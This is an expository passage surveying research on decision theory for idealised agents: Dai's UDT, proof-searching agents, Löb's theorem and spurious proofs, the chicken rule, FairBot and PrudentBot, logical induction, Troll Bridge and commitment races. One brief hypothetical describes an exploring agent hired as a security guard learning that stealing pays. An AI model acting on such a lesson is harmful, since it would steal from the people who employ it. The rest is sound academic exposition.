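In one of these problems, which Yudkowsky got from Robin Hanson, ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote. Six of them agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six then offer the four outsiders an eighth each and keep a quarter each for themselves, which all six members of the new coalition prefer. The four agents left with nothing are then ready to join another coalition. Some other majority can always do better, and Yudkowsky had no theory of what ideal agents would do. In his other problem, each agent wants its choice to depend on how the others' choices depend on its own. This leads to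 a regress, which he could stop only when the agents were in symmetrical positions.

An agent that chooses a whole policy still doesn't know what policies other agents will choose. Dai doubted that reasoning about logical correlation would be enough to produce fair outcomes among agents with different goals, since it could not coordinate even the two numbered copies, which had the same goals. UDT1.1 coordinates the copies by having a single program choose for both, which is not possible when the agents run different programs.

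TDT's other gap was that nobody knew how to determine which computations depend on the agent's choice. UDT leaves this question to the agent's mathematical intuition. In the mugging program, a TDT agent would need an arrow from its computation to Omega's prediction, while a UDT agent needs an intuition that assigns a higher probability to a favourable prediction if the agent pays. Dai did not explain how the intuition would reach this result, and McAllister lists the intuition among the things someone must supply before UDT is an algorithm. If the intuition links the wrong computations, the agent will choose wrongly even if it searches policies perfectly.

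UDT also drops the surgery that stops a TDT agent from inferring that a poor action must be good because the agent chose it. Dai's agent supposes that S returns Y and estimates what is then likely, which is closer to how an EDT agent treats its acts. Whether Dai's agent can avoid the mistaken inference depends on an intuition that Dai left unspecified.

Dai called the handling of logical uncertainty an open problem, and expected utility a "temporary placeholder" until somebody solved it. When Yudkowsky suggested that Dai had found a reflectively consistent algorithm, Dai replied that he hadn't, because the proposal had "huge gaps". The most direct way to fill them was to replace the intuition with a procedure a computer could carry out, and the first candidate was a search for mathematical proofs.

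## Agents that decide by searching for proofs

In August 2010 Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who posted on LessWrong, replaced Dai's "mathematical intuition" with a search that a computer could carry out. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, the agent looks for formal proofs that a given output leads to a given utility, then returns the output for which it has proved the highest utility. It doesn't need a graph or a list of its copies. A prediction depends on the agent's choice if the agent can assume it will make that choice and prove what the prediction would be.

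### Proofs about one's own output

Slepnev's setting contains two programs and no uncertainty. One program, agent(), returns a number that stands for an action. The other, world(), runs agent() at some point and returns the resulting utility. The agent can read the source code of both. If 1 means taking only box B and 2 means taking both boxes, Newcomb's problem takes three lines:

```
box A = 1,000
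box B = 0 if agent() = 2, otherwise 1,000,000
return box B + (box A if agent() = 2, otherwise 0)
```

The second line is the prediction and the third is the actual choice, so the world runs the agent once for each.

The agent goes through every proof up to some maximum length and keeps those that end in a statement of the form "agent() = a implies world() = u". It then picks the largest u it found and returns the corresponding a. In Newcomb's problem, replacing agent() with 2 gives 1,000, and replacing it with 1 gives 1,000,000. Both proofs are short and neither requires the agent to look at its own code, so it finds them and returns 1.

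One of these two statements must have a false premise, because the agent is a fixed program and will return only one of the numbers. In formal logic, "P implies Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. If the agent returns 1, then "agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000" is true, but so is "agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000,000,000". An agent that found a proof of this last statement would take both boxes.

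Slepnev's answer is that the agent can't find such a proof unless arithmetic is inconsistent. If it did, a billion would be the largest utility on its list, so it would return 2 and receive 1,000. The proof would then have derived a false conclusion from true axioms. More generally, if the agent could prove two different utilities for the same action, it could prove that it won't take that action. It could then prove any utility at all for the action, including one large enough that the agent would take it. As long as the limit on proof length leaves room for these extra steps, the agent will find only one utility for each action.

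The agent can't use this argument to conclude that it won't take both boxes, and then derive nonsense from that, because the argument assumes that the agent's axioms are consistent. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. So although the agent has its complete source code, it can't work out its choice before making it. It is a working example of the deliberating agent Yudkowsky had described, which doesn't yet know which of its options are impossible.

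The method also works when the world contains a copy of the agent. If world() calls a second program, agent2(), that provably returns the same number as agent(), the agent can prove this and the rest of the argument still holds. In *Controlling Constant Programs*, posted the following month, Nesov stressed that world() does not take an action as input. It is a constant program with one fixed output, and the agent influences that output only through the logical consequences of its own output. Yudkowsky had also defined dependence by what an agent can infer, but he let the agent use its observations, whereas Slepnev's agent reasons only from source code. Using observations is how a digit of pi came to depend on the choice of Yudkowsky's agent.

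The difference between looking for proofs and looking for truths matters because an adviser who says only true things can still steer the agent to a terrible choice. One commenter imagined a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. An adviser tells the agent that if it takes action 1 it will get 1, and if it takes action 2 it will get 5. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both statements are then true, the first only because the agent didn't take action 1. Requiring Dai's mathematical intuition to be accurate is therefore not enough to specify it.

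### Löb's theorem

Proofs are less safe than Slepnev's argument suggests, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. Proofs in PA can be coded as numbers, so PA can express statements about its own proofs, such as "P is provable".

Löb showed that PA can prove "if P is provable in PA, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove. This is surprising because the claim amounts only to trusting PA's proofs.

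The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself, built by the same technique that let Yudkowsky's formula refer to its own output. L is the sentence "if L is provable, then P". Assume that PA proves "if P is provable, then P". PA can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose L is provable. Then PA can also prove that L is provable, because checking a proof is a mechanical task. Combining this fact with L gives a proof of P.
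2. So if L is provable, P is provable. By the assumption, P is then true.
3. "If L is provable, then P" is the sentence L, and PA has just proved it.
4. L is therefore provable, and by step 2, P is true.

Löb's theorem matters for an agent that acts on proofs, because finding a proof about its own behaviour can cause that behaviour. If PA can show that a proof of some statement would make the agent act so that the statement came true, then by Löb's theorem the proof exists. For most mathematical statements the theorem is a curiosity, because proving something about prime numbers doesn't make it true.

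### Five dollars or ten

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the danger with a simple decision problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The world program returns 5 if the agent takes the five and 10 if it takes the ten. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y", where x is greater than y. It takes the five if it finds such a proof and the ten otherwise.

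It is less obvious than it seems that the agent will find no such proof and will take the ten. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets $5, and if it takes the ten it gets $0".

1. Suppose P is provable. An agent that searches for long enough will find the proof.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, it will take the five.
3. The first half of P is then true, because the agent takes the five and gets $5. The second half is true because the agent doesn't take the ten, and anything follows from a false premise.
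4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's formal system can carry out steps 1 to 3, so it proves this conditional.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a "spurious proof", although it contains no mistake and its conclusion is true. The agent takes the five because it can prove that the ten is worth nothing, and it can prove that only because it takes the five. More thinking doesn't help, since the agent reaches this result by thinking for long enough. This agent underrates the ten, whereas Drescher's agent overrated the action A6 by reasoning backwards from its choice.

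The example is slightly contrived, because the agent's code takes the five when it finds a proof and the ten when it doesn't. If the code were reversed, the same reasoning would lead it to take the ten, though for no better reason. A less contrived agent would look for any proofs about what each action yields, starting with the shortest, and take the better action. It would do well in this simple world because the legitimate proofs are only a line or two long, so it would find them first.

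Slepnev showed in March 2012 how that approach can fail. He credited Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs were a problem. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, the agent gets 5 for action 1 and 10 for any other action. It receives a proof from outside and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is at least as good as the rest, the agent takes that action. The proof comes from a program that searches for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields at most 5. If that statement has a proof, the program will find it, the agent will take action 1, and the statement will be true. By Löb's theorem, the proof exists, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 5 instead of 10.

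This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the world runs a long calculation before paying out the 10. A genuine proof about that option has to follow the calculation to the end, but a spurious proof can skip it and be as short as before. A program that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs could then find the spurious one first. If the calculation ended in 0 instead of 10, the same program might make the right choice for the wrong reason, and someone testing it would not notice the problem.

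People often suggest that a real agent would never be certain about its own behaviour, since its hardware might fail. Demski and Garrabrant reply that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake when it reasons about the 95% case. A more promising fix is to have the agent occasionally act at random, at moments it can't predict, so that it sometimes takes the ten and learns what it is worth.

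Random exploration works for the two bills but not when others respond to the agent's policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that explores this way applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. The interviewer may still hire an agent that steals only as a rare random event, so the agent could learn from experience that stealing is profitable. If it then stole routinely, the interviewer would see this in the code and wouldn't hire it.

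### Playing chicken with the universe

Nesov found a fix in 2011. Before the agent compares any utilities, it checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action. If it can, it takes that action immediately. Researchers call this "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers head towards each other to see who swerves first.

In December 2011 Slepnev combined the rule with a halting oracle, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will eventually stop. No computer can do this in general. With such a device, the agent can ask whether a search for a particular proof would ever succeed, so it needs no length limit. Its procedure has three steps:

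1. If the formal system proves that the agent won't take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a utility that the system proves would follow from it. If some action has no such proof, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest utility.

In Newcomb's problem, the system proves that one-boxing gives $1,000,000 and two-boxing gives $1,000, as before. Slepnev then showed that it can't prove any other values. If it proved that one-boxing gives $42 as well as $1,000,000, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take one box. By the first step, the agent would then take one box, so the system would have proved something false. So if the system proves only true statements, it proves only these two values, and the agent takes one box. In the five-and-ten problem, a proof that the ten is worth nothing would likewise imply that the agent won't take it, and the agent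 would then take it anyway.

Slepnev wanted the oracle because his 2010 agent needed a maximum proof length, and nothing in the description of a problem determines what that length should be. An agent that searches without a limit and stops at the first proof it finds for each action may stop at a spurious one. With the oracle and the chicken rule, "optimal" has a precise meaning, at least relative to a formal system. If the system proves that one action is best, the agent takes it.

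In the second of their two attempts, Soares and Fallenstein get the same protection without an explicit chicken rule. Their version of proof-based UDT lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome in turn, it goes through the actions and returns the first one that provably leads to that outcome. If it finds no proof for any outcome, it returns a default action.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents, suppose the possible payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The agent first looks for a proof that cooperating or defecting would earn it 3. It finds neither, because its opponent would make the same choice, and an agent earns 3 only by defecting while the other cooperates. It then looks for a way to earn 2, proves that cooperating would do so, and cooperates. The agent doesn't need to be told where its copy is, because any proof about the outcome already takes the copy into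 account.

Starting with the best outcome protects the agent. If PA could prove that the agent won't take some action, it could also prove that the action leads to a payoff of 3. Because the agent checks for 3 first, it would then take either that action, which would contradict PA, or another action with an equally good proof.

In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) studied agents that have a halting oracle and keep the first provable outcome they find for each action. He proved that such an agent can guarantee the best choice, whatever the true payoffs are, only by starting the search for every action with the best possible outcome or something even better. This has the same effect as playing chicken. To derive a spurious proof, the agent must know its own search order, because it has to get from "a proof exists" to "I will find that proof before any other". Suppose it checks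 $0 first for the ten and $5 first for the five. If it could prove that it won't take the ten, it would record the ten as worth $0 and take the five. By Löb's theorem it can therefore prove that it won't take the ten, and it takes the five. Some orders that don't start with the best outcome happen to work in this problem, but none of them works for all payoffs.

The repaired agent needs a halting oracle, so nobody can run it, but it can serve as a definition of good choice, which is all Soares and Fallenstein wanted. Benson-Tilsen also found it unsatisfying that the agent avoids error by deliberately undermining its knowledge of itself. He wasn't sure that such an agent would keep the chicken rule if it could edit its own code. If it would delete the rule, proof-based UDT fails the test of reflective consistency that TDT failed in counterfactual mugging.

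Researchers working on these agents later constructed a game in which the chicken rule leads the agent to choose the worse action. Action 2 always pays $5. Action 1 pays $10, unless PA can prove that the agent won't take it, in which case it pays nothing. PA can't prove this, so action 1 would pay $10. But by another Löbian argument, PA can prove that if the agent takes action 1, it is playing chicken, which means PA has proved that it won't take action 1. PA therefore proves that the agent gets nothing if it takes action 1, and the agent settles for $5. The chicken rule keeps the agent from ruling an action out, but the agent then evaluates that action on the assumption that it is playing chicken.

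### When my choice depends on how yours depends on mine

In his July 2009 list of problems he couldn't solve, Yudkowsky described a difficulty that arises when the other party is more complicated than a predictor or an exact copy. Suppose two agents who can predict each other play a Prisoner's Dilemma. The first shouldn't cooperate merely because it expects the second to cooperate, since it could then do better by defecting. It should cooperate only when the second will cooperate if and only if the first does. But the second agent applies the same test to the first, so each one's choice depends on how the other's choice depends on its own, and so on without end.

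TDT worked only when the agent could treat the other party's choice as a function of the agent's own choice alone. This is true of Newcomb's predictor by definition, and of a player in the same position as the agent by symmetry.

Game theorists had studied a version of this problem in which each player submits a program that can read the other program's source code before it moves. Moshe Tennenholtz defined a "program equilibrium" as a pair of programs where neither player would gain by submitting a different one. The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate, and neither player can gain by switching. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) points out that adding a harmless comment to one program's code is enough to make the other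 defect. Simulating the opponent doesn't work either, because two programs that simulate each other will run forever.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, a program that decides by searching for proofs. FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If PA proves only truths, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates, because FairBot cooperates only after proving that the opponent will too.

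Slepnev was the first to prove that two FairBots cooperate with each other. The result isn't obvious, because although mutual cooperation is consistent with their rule, mutual defection seems to be too. Suppose two people write the program separately, so the two versions have different code. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

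1. If A is provable, the second program finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true. Likewise, if B is provable, A is true.
2. Suppose "A and B" is provable. Then A is provable and B is provable, so by step 1 both are true.
3. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A and B. Each program finds the proof it needs and cooperates.

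The same step that made the five-and-ten agent fail leads to cooperation here. A proof of cooperation would cause cooperation, so the proof exists. The result is cooperation only because FairBot looks for proofs of cooperation. If two programs each defected on finding a proof that the other would defect, and cooperated otherwise, the same argument would show that they both defect.

This stops the regress for FairBots. Neither program has to move first or simulate the other, and they can be written in different programming languages or use somewhat different formal systems. But FairBot applies only part of Yudkowsky's test. It also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting.

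PrudentBot, a second program by Barasz and colleagues, cooperates if PA proves that the opponent will cooperate with it and a slightly stronger system proves that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. The added second condition is a stand-in for testing whether the opponent's cooperation depends on what it gets in return.

| Opponent | FairBot's move | PrudentBot's move |
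| --- | --- | --- |
| CooperateBot | Cooperate | Defect |
| DefectBot | Defect | Defect |
| FairBot | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| PrudentBot | Cooperate | Cooperate |

The stronger system is PA plus an axiom that PA is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot will cooperate. Proving that FairBot defects therefore requires showing that no such proof exists. PA can't show this, because an inconsistent system would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, and PA can't prove its own consistency. If PrudentBot used plain PA for both checks, it would fail to cooperate with itself.

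Barasz and colleagues also proved that some check on a third party is necessary to cooperate with FairBot while defecting against CooperateBot. They studied "modal agents", which base their moves only on what they can prove about how the opponent acts towards them and towards simpler modal agents. Suppose a modal agent considers only how the opponent acts towards it, and provably cooperates with FairBot. FairBot then provably cooperates back, as CooperateBot does. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

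Barasz and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to answer the objection, which some readers may have, that FairBot is nicer because it doesn't exploit a trusting opponent. Someone with a cold can stay at home or go out and infect people. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, where it might cause a full outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs this is a Prisoner's Dilemma against a CooperateBot, yet nobody thinks she should infect her friends in return for the virus not mutating. The example shows that "cooperating" with something that doesn't respond to you can be absurd, but it is less relevant to a trusting person, whose interests most of us would care about anyway.

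Neither PrudentBot nor any other program can be the best against every opponent. TrollBot cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot, which defects against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues thought nobody should expect to meet a TrollBot in practice, but they couldn't turn this into a formal definition of the best modal agent. They also described a family of slower versions of FairBot, which rely on stronger and stronger assumptions of consistency. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to reach mutual cooperation with versions that are slow enough.

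The setting is also artificial, because each program has perfect access to the other's code and the original proofs put no limit on how long the programs search. Critch addressed the unlimited search by proving a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited memory and processing speed. Such agents can still reach mutual cooperation. Later work on cooperating programs continues to use FairBot as a standard example. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the Löbian argument in its appendix on the Prisoner's Dilemma to show that two FairBots are in equilibrium.

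A bigger limitation is that FairBot and PrudentBot don't maximise anything. Their designers saw that mutual cooperation was a good result in the Prisoner's Dilemma and wrote programs that look for proofs of it. In a game with several reasonable results, somebody would have to choose which one the programs should look for. Barasz and colleagues list such games as an open problem, along with three agents that must divide a prize by majority agreement, a smaller version of Hanson's pie problem. In the discussion under Slepnev's halting-oracle post, people working on agents that do maximise utility reported similar trouble. They could easily handle identical programs with identical payoffs, but they had "no foothold at all" when the payoffs differed, and no good account of an agent that can simulate its predictor.

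### Why false premises still cause trouble

FairBot avoids spurious proofs about its own options because it doesn't compare them. It only tries to prove what its opponent will do, not what would happen if it acted differently. An agent that maximises utility has to consider what would happen under each action, and proof-based UDT represents this as a logical implication from the action to its outcome. Since the agent takes only one action, the implications for all the others have false premises.

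The chicken rule prevents the agent from proving that a premise about its own action is false, but it doesn't turn these implications into good accounts of what would have happened. Soares and Fallenstein noticed that the rule doesn't give this protection when the question is about a different agent. Their example is a program that always returns Low, although it could in principle return High, Medium or Low for payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. Their algorithm can easily prove that this program doesn't return Medium. It follows that if the program returned Medium, the payoff would be 3. If the algorithm considers Medium before High, it reports Medium as the best action available.

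This gap is serious because Soares and Fallenstein wanted a procedure that would work for any agent in an environment, and proof search works only for the agent doing the search. Slepnev had warned in 2010 that his method explained only counterfactuals about oneself, and that an agent using it to reason about another agent would "fail miserably".

People have tried to separate serious implications from silly ones directly. One commenter under the halting-oracle post suggested calling an implication silly if its shortest proof works by proving its premise false. Slepnev replied that he could defeat any such test by adjusting the formal system so that some proofs became longer than others. Another suggestion was to accept only implications that the agent can prove without looking at its own code. This works for Newcomb's problem as Slepnev wrote it, but not if the predictor uses a differently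 written program that the agent must first prove equivalent to its own.

Demski and Garrabrant compare these agents with people, who have no trouble taking the $10. Someone who knows she will take the $10 can still consider taking the $5. She may even think something absurd about that option, such as "I'd have to be blind", but she still sees that $5 is worth less. A formal agent can instead take the $5 while holding an equally absurd belief about the $10. Nobody has worked out how people avoid this.

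Proof search also gives no answer when the agent can't prove what will happen. If a predictor is right 999 times out of 1,000, no proof connects the agent's choice to the contents of box B in a particular game. The natural extension is to calculate each action's expected utility conditional on the agent outputting that action. But an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs gives probability zero to every action except the one it will take, which brings back EDT's 0/0 problem. Benson-Tilsen considered a chicken rule, in which the agent immediately takes any action that has probability zero. He found that, in the best available framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, this rule might give those actions only infinitesimal probabilities. Benson-Tilsen, Soares and Fallenstein all thought it more promising to study agents that haven't yet worked out everything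 that follows from what they know.

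## Uncertainty about mathematics and the limits of ignoring evidence

An agent that has the predictor's source code, but not enough time to run it, needs probabilities for mathematical facts such as "this program will output 'one box'". Yudkowsky suggested asking a human mathematician for them, and Dai left them to a "mathematical intuition" that he did not specify.

Standard probability theory doesn't help, because anyone who followed its rules exactly would already be certain of every digit of pi. A theory for agents with limited time has to let them be unsure of things they could in principle work out, without letting them believe just anything.

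### A market in mathematical statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and refines these probabilities over time. The statements include claims about the outputs of long computations and about the algorithm's own probabilities.

The algorithm runs an imaginary market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The price of the share is the statement's probability, so a price of $0.30 means 30%. Each day has three steps:

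1. A theorem prover adds some newly proved statements to a public list.
2. Traders, which are simple programs, submit rules for what they would buy or sell at each possible set of prices. A trader must run reasonably fast, and a small change in prices may change its orders only slightly.
3. The algorithm looks for prices at which the traders, taken together, can make almost no profit, however the undecided statements turn out.

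Such prices always exist, by a fixed-point theorem that relies on the traders' orders changing smoothly. The algorithm finds them by trying one set of fractions after another, which is far too slow for practical use.

A trader "exploits" the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. A logical inductor is any process for setting prices that no efficient trader can exploit. Traders may still make a limited amount of money while the market is learning.

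This produces sensible probabilities. Suppose, for example, that the market charged $0.90 for "the nth digit of pi is even" for every n. A trader could sell one such share a day, gaining $0.90 whenever the digit was odd and losing $0.10 whenever it was even. About half the known digits are even, so the trader would gain $0.40 a day on average, indefinitely. The price therefore has to move towards $0.50, unless some trader finds a quick way to tell which digits are even. Similarly, if theorems with very long proofs follow an easily recognised pattern, traders can profit from it before the proofs arrive, and the prices come to reflect it.

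This gives Dai's agent the principled probability it lacked for what an unfinished computation will output. But an agent also needs to know what would follow from each of its actions.

### Bets that never pay out

The obvious rule is EDT's, where the agent looks up the market's expected utility conditional on each action and takes the action with the highest value. Scott Garrabrant described two obstacles to this, and he called the first "untaken actions are not observable".

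His example is the choice between $5 and $10, which the agent now faces every day. It takes the $5 if the market's expected utility is higher conditional on taking the $5 than on taking the $10, and otherwise takes the $10. Ideally it would learn to take the $10, but Garrabrant showed that with some logical inductors it settles on the $5.

A trader might start with most of the money in the market and place conditional bets, which the market refunds if the condition turns out to be false. It bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the five and nothing if it takes the ten. The agent sees the resulting prices and takes the five. The first bet was accurate and the market refunds the second, absurd one, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same tomorrow. Other traders are too poor to shift the price, and they couldn't profit from betting against the absurd bet, since the market would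 refund them too.

This is the same problem as the spurious proof, with prices in place of proofs. Logical induction guarantees that nobody makes unlimited profits, but that barely constrains the prices of bets that the market always refunds.

The rich trader may seem contrived, but a researcher answering this objection said that people look at worst cases because the market's behaviour is hard to analyse precisely. Another commenter correctly noted that an inductor gets this example right if it gives probability 1 to everything already proved, because it is easy to prove that the ten pays $10. But the reason for using probabilities was to handle cases where the agent has no such proof.

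A more general fix is to make the agent explore. Whenever the market gives an action less than a 1% chance, say, the agent takes it. The absurd bets then lose money, and the agent learns to take the ten on about 99% of days. An agent that makes many decisions this way will sometimes do something disastrous. Garrabrant thought a bigger problem was that an action taken in order to explore can have different consequences from the same action taken because it looked best, especially if somebody is predicting the agent.

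He illustrated this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is the market itself. The agent receives the bill it takes, plus $100 multiplied by the market's probability that it would take the five. With 1% exploration, its payoffs are roughly as follows:

| | Market 99% sure of the five | Market 99% sure of the ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the five | $104 | $6 |
| Take the ten | $109 | $11 |

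The market can't predict when the agent will explore, so its forecast on a given day is the same whichever bill the agent takes. Each time the agent explores, it finds that the ten is worth $5 more. It ends up nearly always taking the ten and getting $11, when it could have had $104. So an agent using EDT's formula has learned to reason like a causal decision theorist. It also learns to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an equally powerful opponent that tries to imitate it, because the opponent doesn't foresee its random defections.

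### No earlier beliefs to return to

Garrabrant's second obstacle concerns updatelessness. An agent learns a random bit and then takes $5 or $10. A very powerful predictor can forecast even the agent's exploration, but doesn't know the bit. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets up to $100, in proportion to the predictor's confidence that the agent would have taken the $5 if the bit had been 0.

| Policy | Bit is 0 | Bit is 1 | Average |
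| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always take the ten | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Take the five on 0 and the ten on 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |

An agent that sees a 0 takes the $10, because the prediction no longer affects its payoff. An agent that sees a 1 would like the predictor to expect it to take the $5 on seeing a 0, but it can't influence what it would have done in that case, so it also takes the $10. It averages $10. Before it learned the bit, it would have chosen to commit to acting differently, so it fails the test of reflective consistency.

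The case has everyday parallels. Someone who wants to be able to keep secrets has a reason to refuse certain questions even when she has nothing to hide. If she refused only when she had a secret, her refusal would give that away. Poker players face the same problem with every hand, because the way they play can reveal their cards.

UDT solves this for an ordinary Bayesian agent by choosing the policy that is best according to the probabilities the agent had before it saw the bit. A logical inductor can't do this as easily, because its prices come from a market in which traders have gained and lost money over time, rather than from updating a fixed prior on evidence. Garrabrant knew of an attempt to build inductors with such a prior, but said it didn't work for this purpose.

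### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule and exploration both make an agent occasionally do what it would otherwise reject. Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents results by Sam Eisenstat in which this safeguard misleads the agent. These results extend the game in which the chicken rule cost a proof-based agent $5.

An agent wants to get across a river. Crossing the bridge safely is worth 10, and wading through the stream instead is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". The agent follows two rules:

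1. If it gives crossing a probability of 0, it crosses. If it gives not crossing a probability of 0, it doesn't cross. This is the chicken rule.
2. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and stays off the bridge if they are equal.

If the chicken rule makes the agent cross, the troll blows up the bridge. The rule can do this only if the agent's logic is inconsistent, because it applies only when the agent is certain that it won't cross. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents the agent from proving that its logic is consistent, but the agent can still think an inconsistency very unlikely. A sensible agent would weigh the small risk against the gain and cross.

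Let B be the statement "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up".

1. Suppose B is provable. The agent's probabilities respect proofs, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from wading.
2. Suppose it crosses anyway. It can't have crossed because crossing looked better, so it must have followed the chicken rule.
3. The troll then blows up the bridge. So if B is provable, B is true.
4. The agent's logic can carry out steps 1 to 3. By Löb's theorem, it proves B.
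5. The agent is now certain that crossing would blow up the bridge, and it wades.

The agent refuses to cross because it regards the explosion as certain, not because it is cautious. It would still refuse if the explosion lowered its utility by only a millionth of a unit. Making it cross when the options tie doesn't help, since the troll can then count a tie as a dumb reason too. The argument requires only that the agent eventually finds this proof and believes it, not that it knows every logical truth.

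Experience does not solve the agent's problem either. In the version for an agent that explores at random, the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses in order to explore. An agent that uses a logical inductor may cross successfully for a long time, earning 10 on each trip, then find the proof and never cross again. A simple learning program that does no logical reasoning may also learn from its exploratory crossings to avoid the bridge, but it will keep crossing if it starts out optimistic enough.

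One commenter thought the agent's reasoning was sane. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It has then proved its own consistency, which means it is inconsistent, so the bridge blows up. Demski replied that a chess player considering an unusual move shouldn't assume that she would have to be mad to play it and would therefore play terribly afterwards. Otherwise she may keep rejecting a good move because it looks mad, when it looks that way only because she always rejects it.

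Demski's reply seems right, and it resembles the reason for preferring surgery to inference in TDT. He compares the agent with an EDT agent facing the smoking lesion. Surgery would set the output to "cross" without inferring anything about why, so the agent's logic would almost certainly remain sound and the bridge safe. But nobody has said how to perform surgery on a body of proofs.

Demski calls the result a catch-22 because agents need something like the chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs, but that rule leads to the bad proof here. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (Demski, 2021), he suggested treating counterfactuals as subjective, as many people treat probabilities. An agent could then hold a wide range of views about what would happen if it crossed, subject to a few consistency constraints. A proof that crossing ends badly would not by itself force the agent to stay off the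 bridge, and the argument would fail at its first step. But in Newcomb's problem, the agent used just this kind of proof to work out what taking one box was worth. An account of the constraints would have to explain why the agent should trust that proof but not this one.

### A mugging with a digit of pi

Under UDT, an agent should ignore what it has learned about a coin when it chooses its policy. It is less clear whether the agent should also ignore what it has learned about mathematics. *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* uses the name "counterlogical mugging" for a version of Omega's offer in which a digit of pi replaces the coin.

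Suppose Omega asks the agent to name a very large number n, so that the agent knows Omega hasn't picked a convenient digit. Omega then calculates the nth digit of pi. If the digit is odd, Omega asks for $100. If it is even, Omega pays $10,000, provided it predicts the agent would have paid on an odd digit. The agent can't calculate the digit itself, so it gives each case a 50% chance, and paying is worth $4,950 on average, as it was with the coin.

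Omega now shows the agent a calculation proving that the digit is odd. The agent would have bound itself to pay before it saw the proof, so if it refuses, it is open to the same charge of inconsistency as an agent that refuses after a coin toss. But the cases differ in two ways.

A coin that landed tails could have landed heads, but the digit of pi could never have been even. To follow its earlier policy, the agent has to give 50% weight to a claim it can now disprove, and work out what Omega would have done in a mathematically impossible situation. For roughly this reason, one commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) would pay after any single coin toss but leaned towards never paying when the outcome depends on a digit of pi.

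The other difference is that there is no obvious moment to go back to. A coin is tossed at a particular time, but the digit was always odd, and only the agent's knowledge changed. The agent can't go back to knowing no mathematics, because it needs arithmetic to work out that paying is worth $4,950. It has to ignore only part of what it knows, and UDT has no rule for choosing which part.

An agent that stores its old beliefs to consult later may still lose the ignorance it needs. *UDT1.01* considers an inductor that stores its beliefs as an algorithm, which a future version of the agent can query with new questions. The algorithm may run for longer on questions about later digits, but with enough time it could calculate the digit itself.

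### An agent that simulates its predictor

Extra mathematical knowledge can harm an agent even in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor has a modest computer and forecasts the agent's choice by reasoning about the agent's source code. The agent has a much faster computer and can run the predictor's entire program before choosing.

Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more whatever the simulation shows, so the agent takes both. The predictor can't run the agent's program to the end, but it can see from the code that the agent will reason this way, so it leaves box B empty and the agent gets $1,000. A slower agent that couldn't run the simulation would treat the prediction as depending on its choice, take only box B, and get $1,000,000 if the predictor could follow its reasoning.

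A proof-based agent that searches long enough will prove what the prediction is and then treat it as a fixed fact, even without an explicit instruction to simulate anyone.

An updateless agent could escape by treating the result of the simulation as an observation. Before running it, the agent would adopt the policy "take one box whatever the simulation shows", using reasoning simple enough for the predictor to follow. But the agent needs to know when to stop thinking and choose a policy. If it thinks too long, it will discover the prediction before choosing, but if it stops too early, it may choose a bad policy. In a more complicated problem, it may not even realise that somebody is predicting it.

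### Commitment races

Stopping early is more dangerous when two agents dealing with each other both do it. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that consequentialists can end up racing to commit as soon as possible, sometimes with disastrous results. By consequentialists he means agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care, for example, whether their options are poor because somebody else behaved maliciously in the past.

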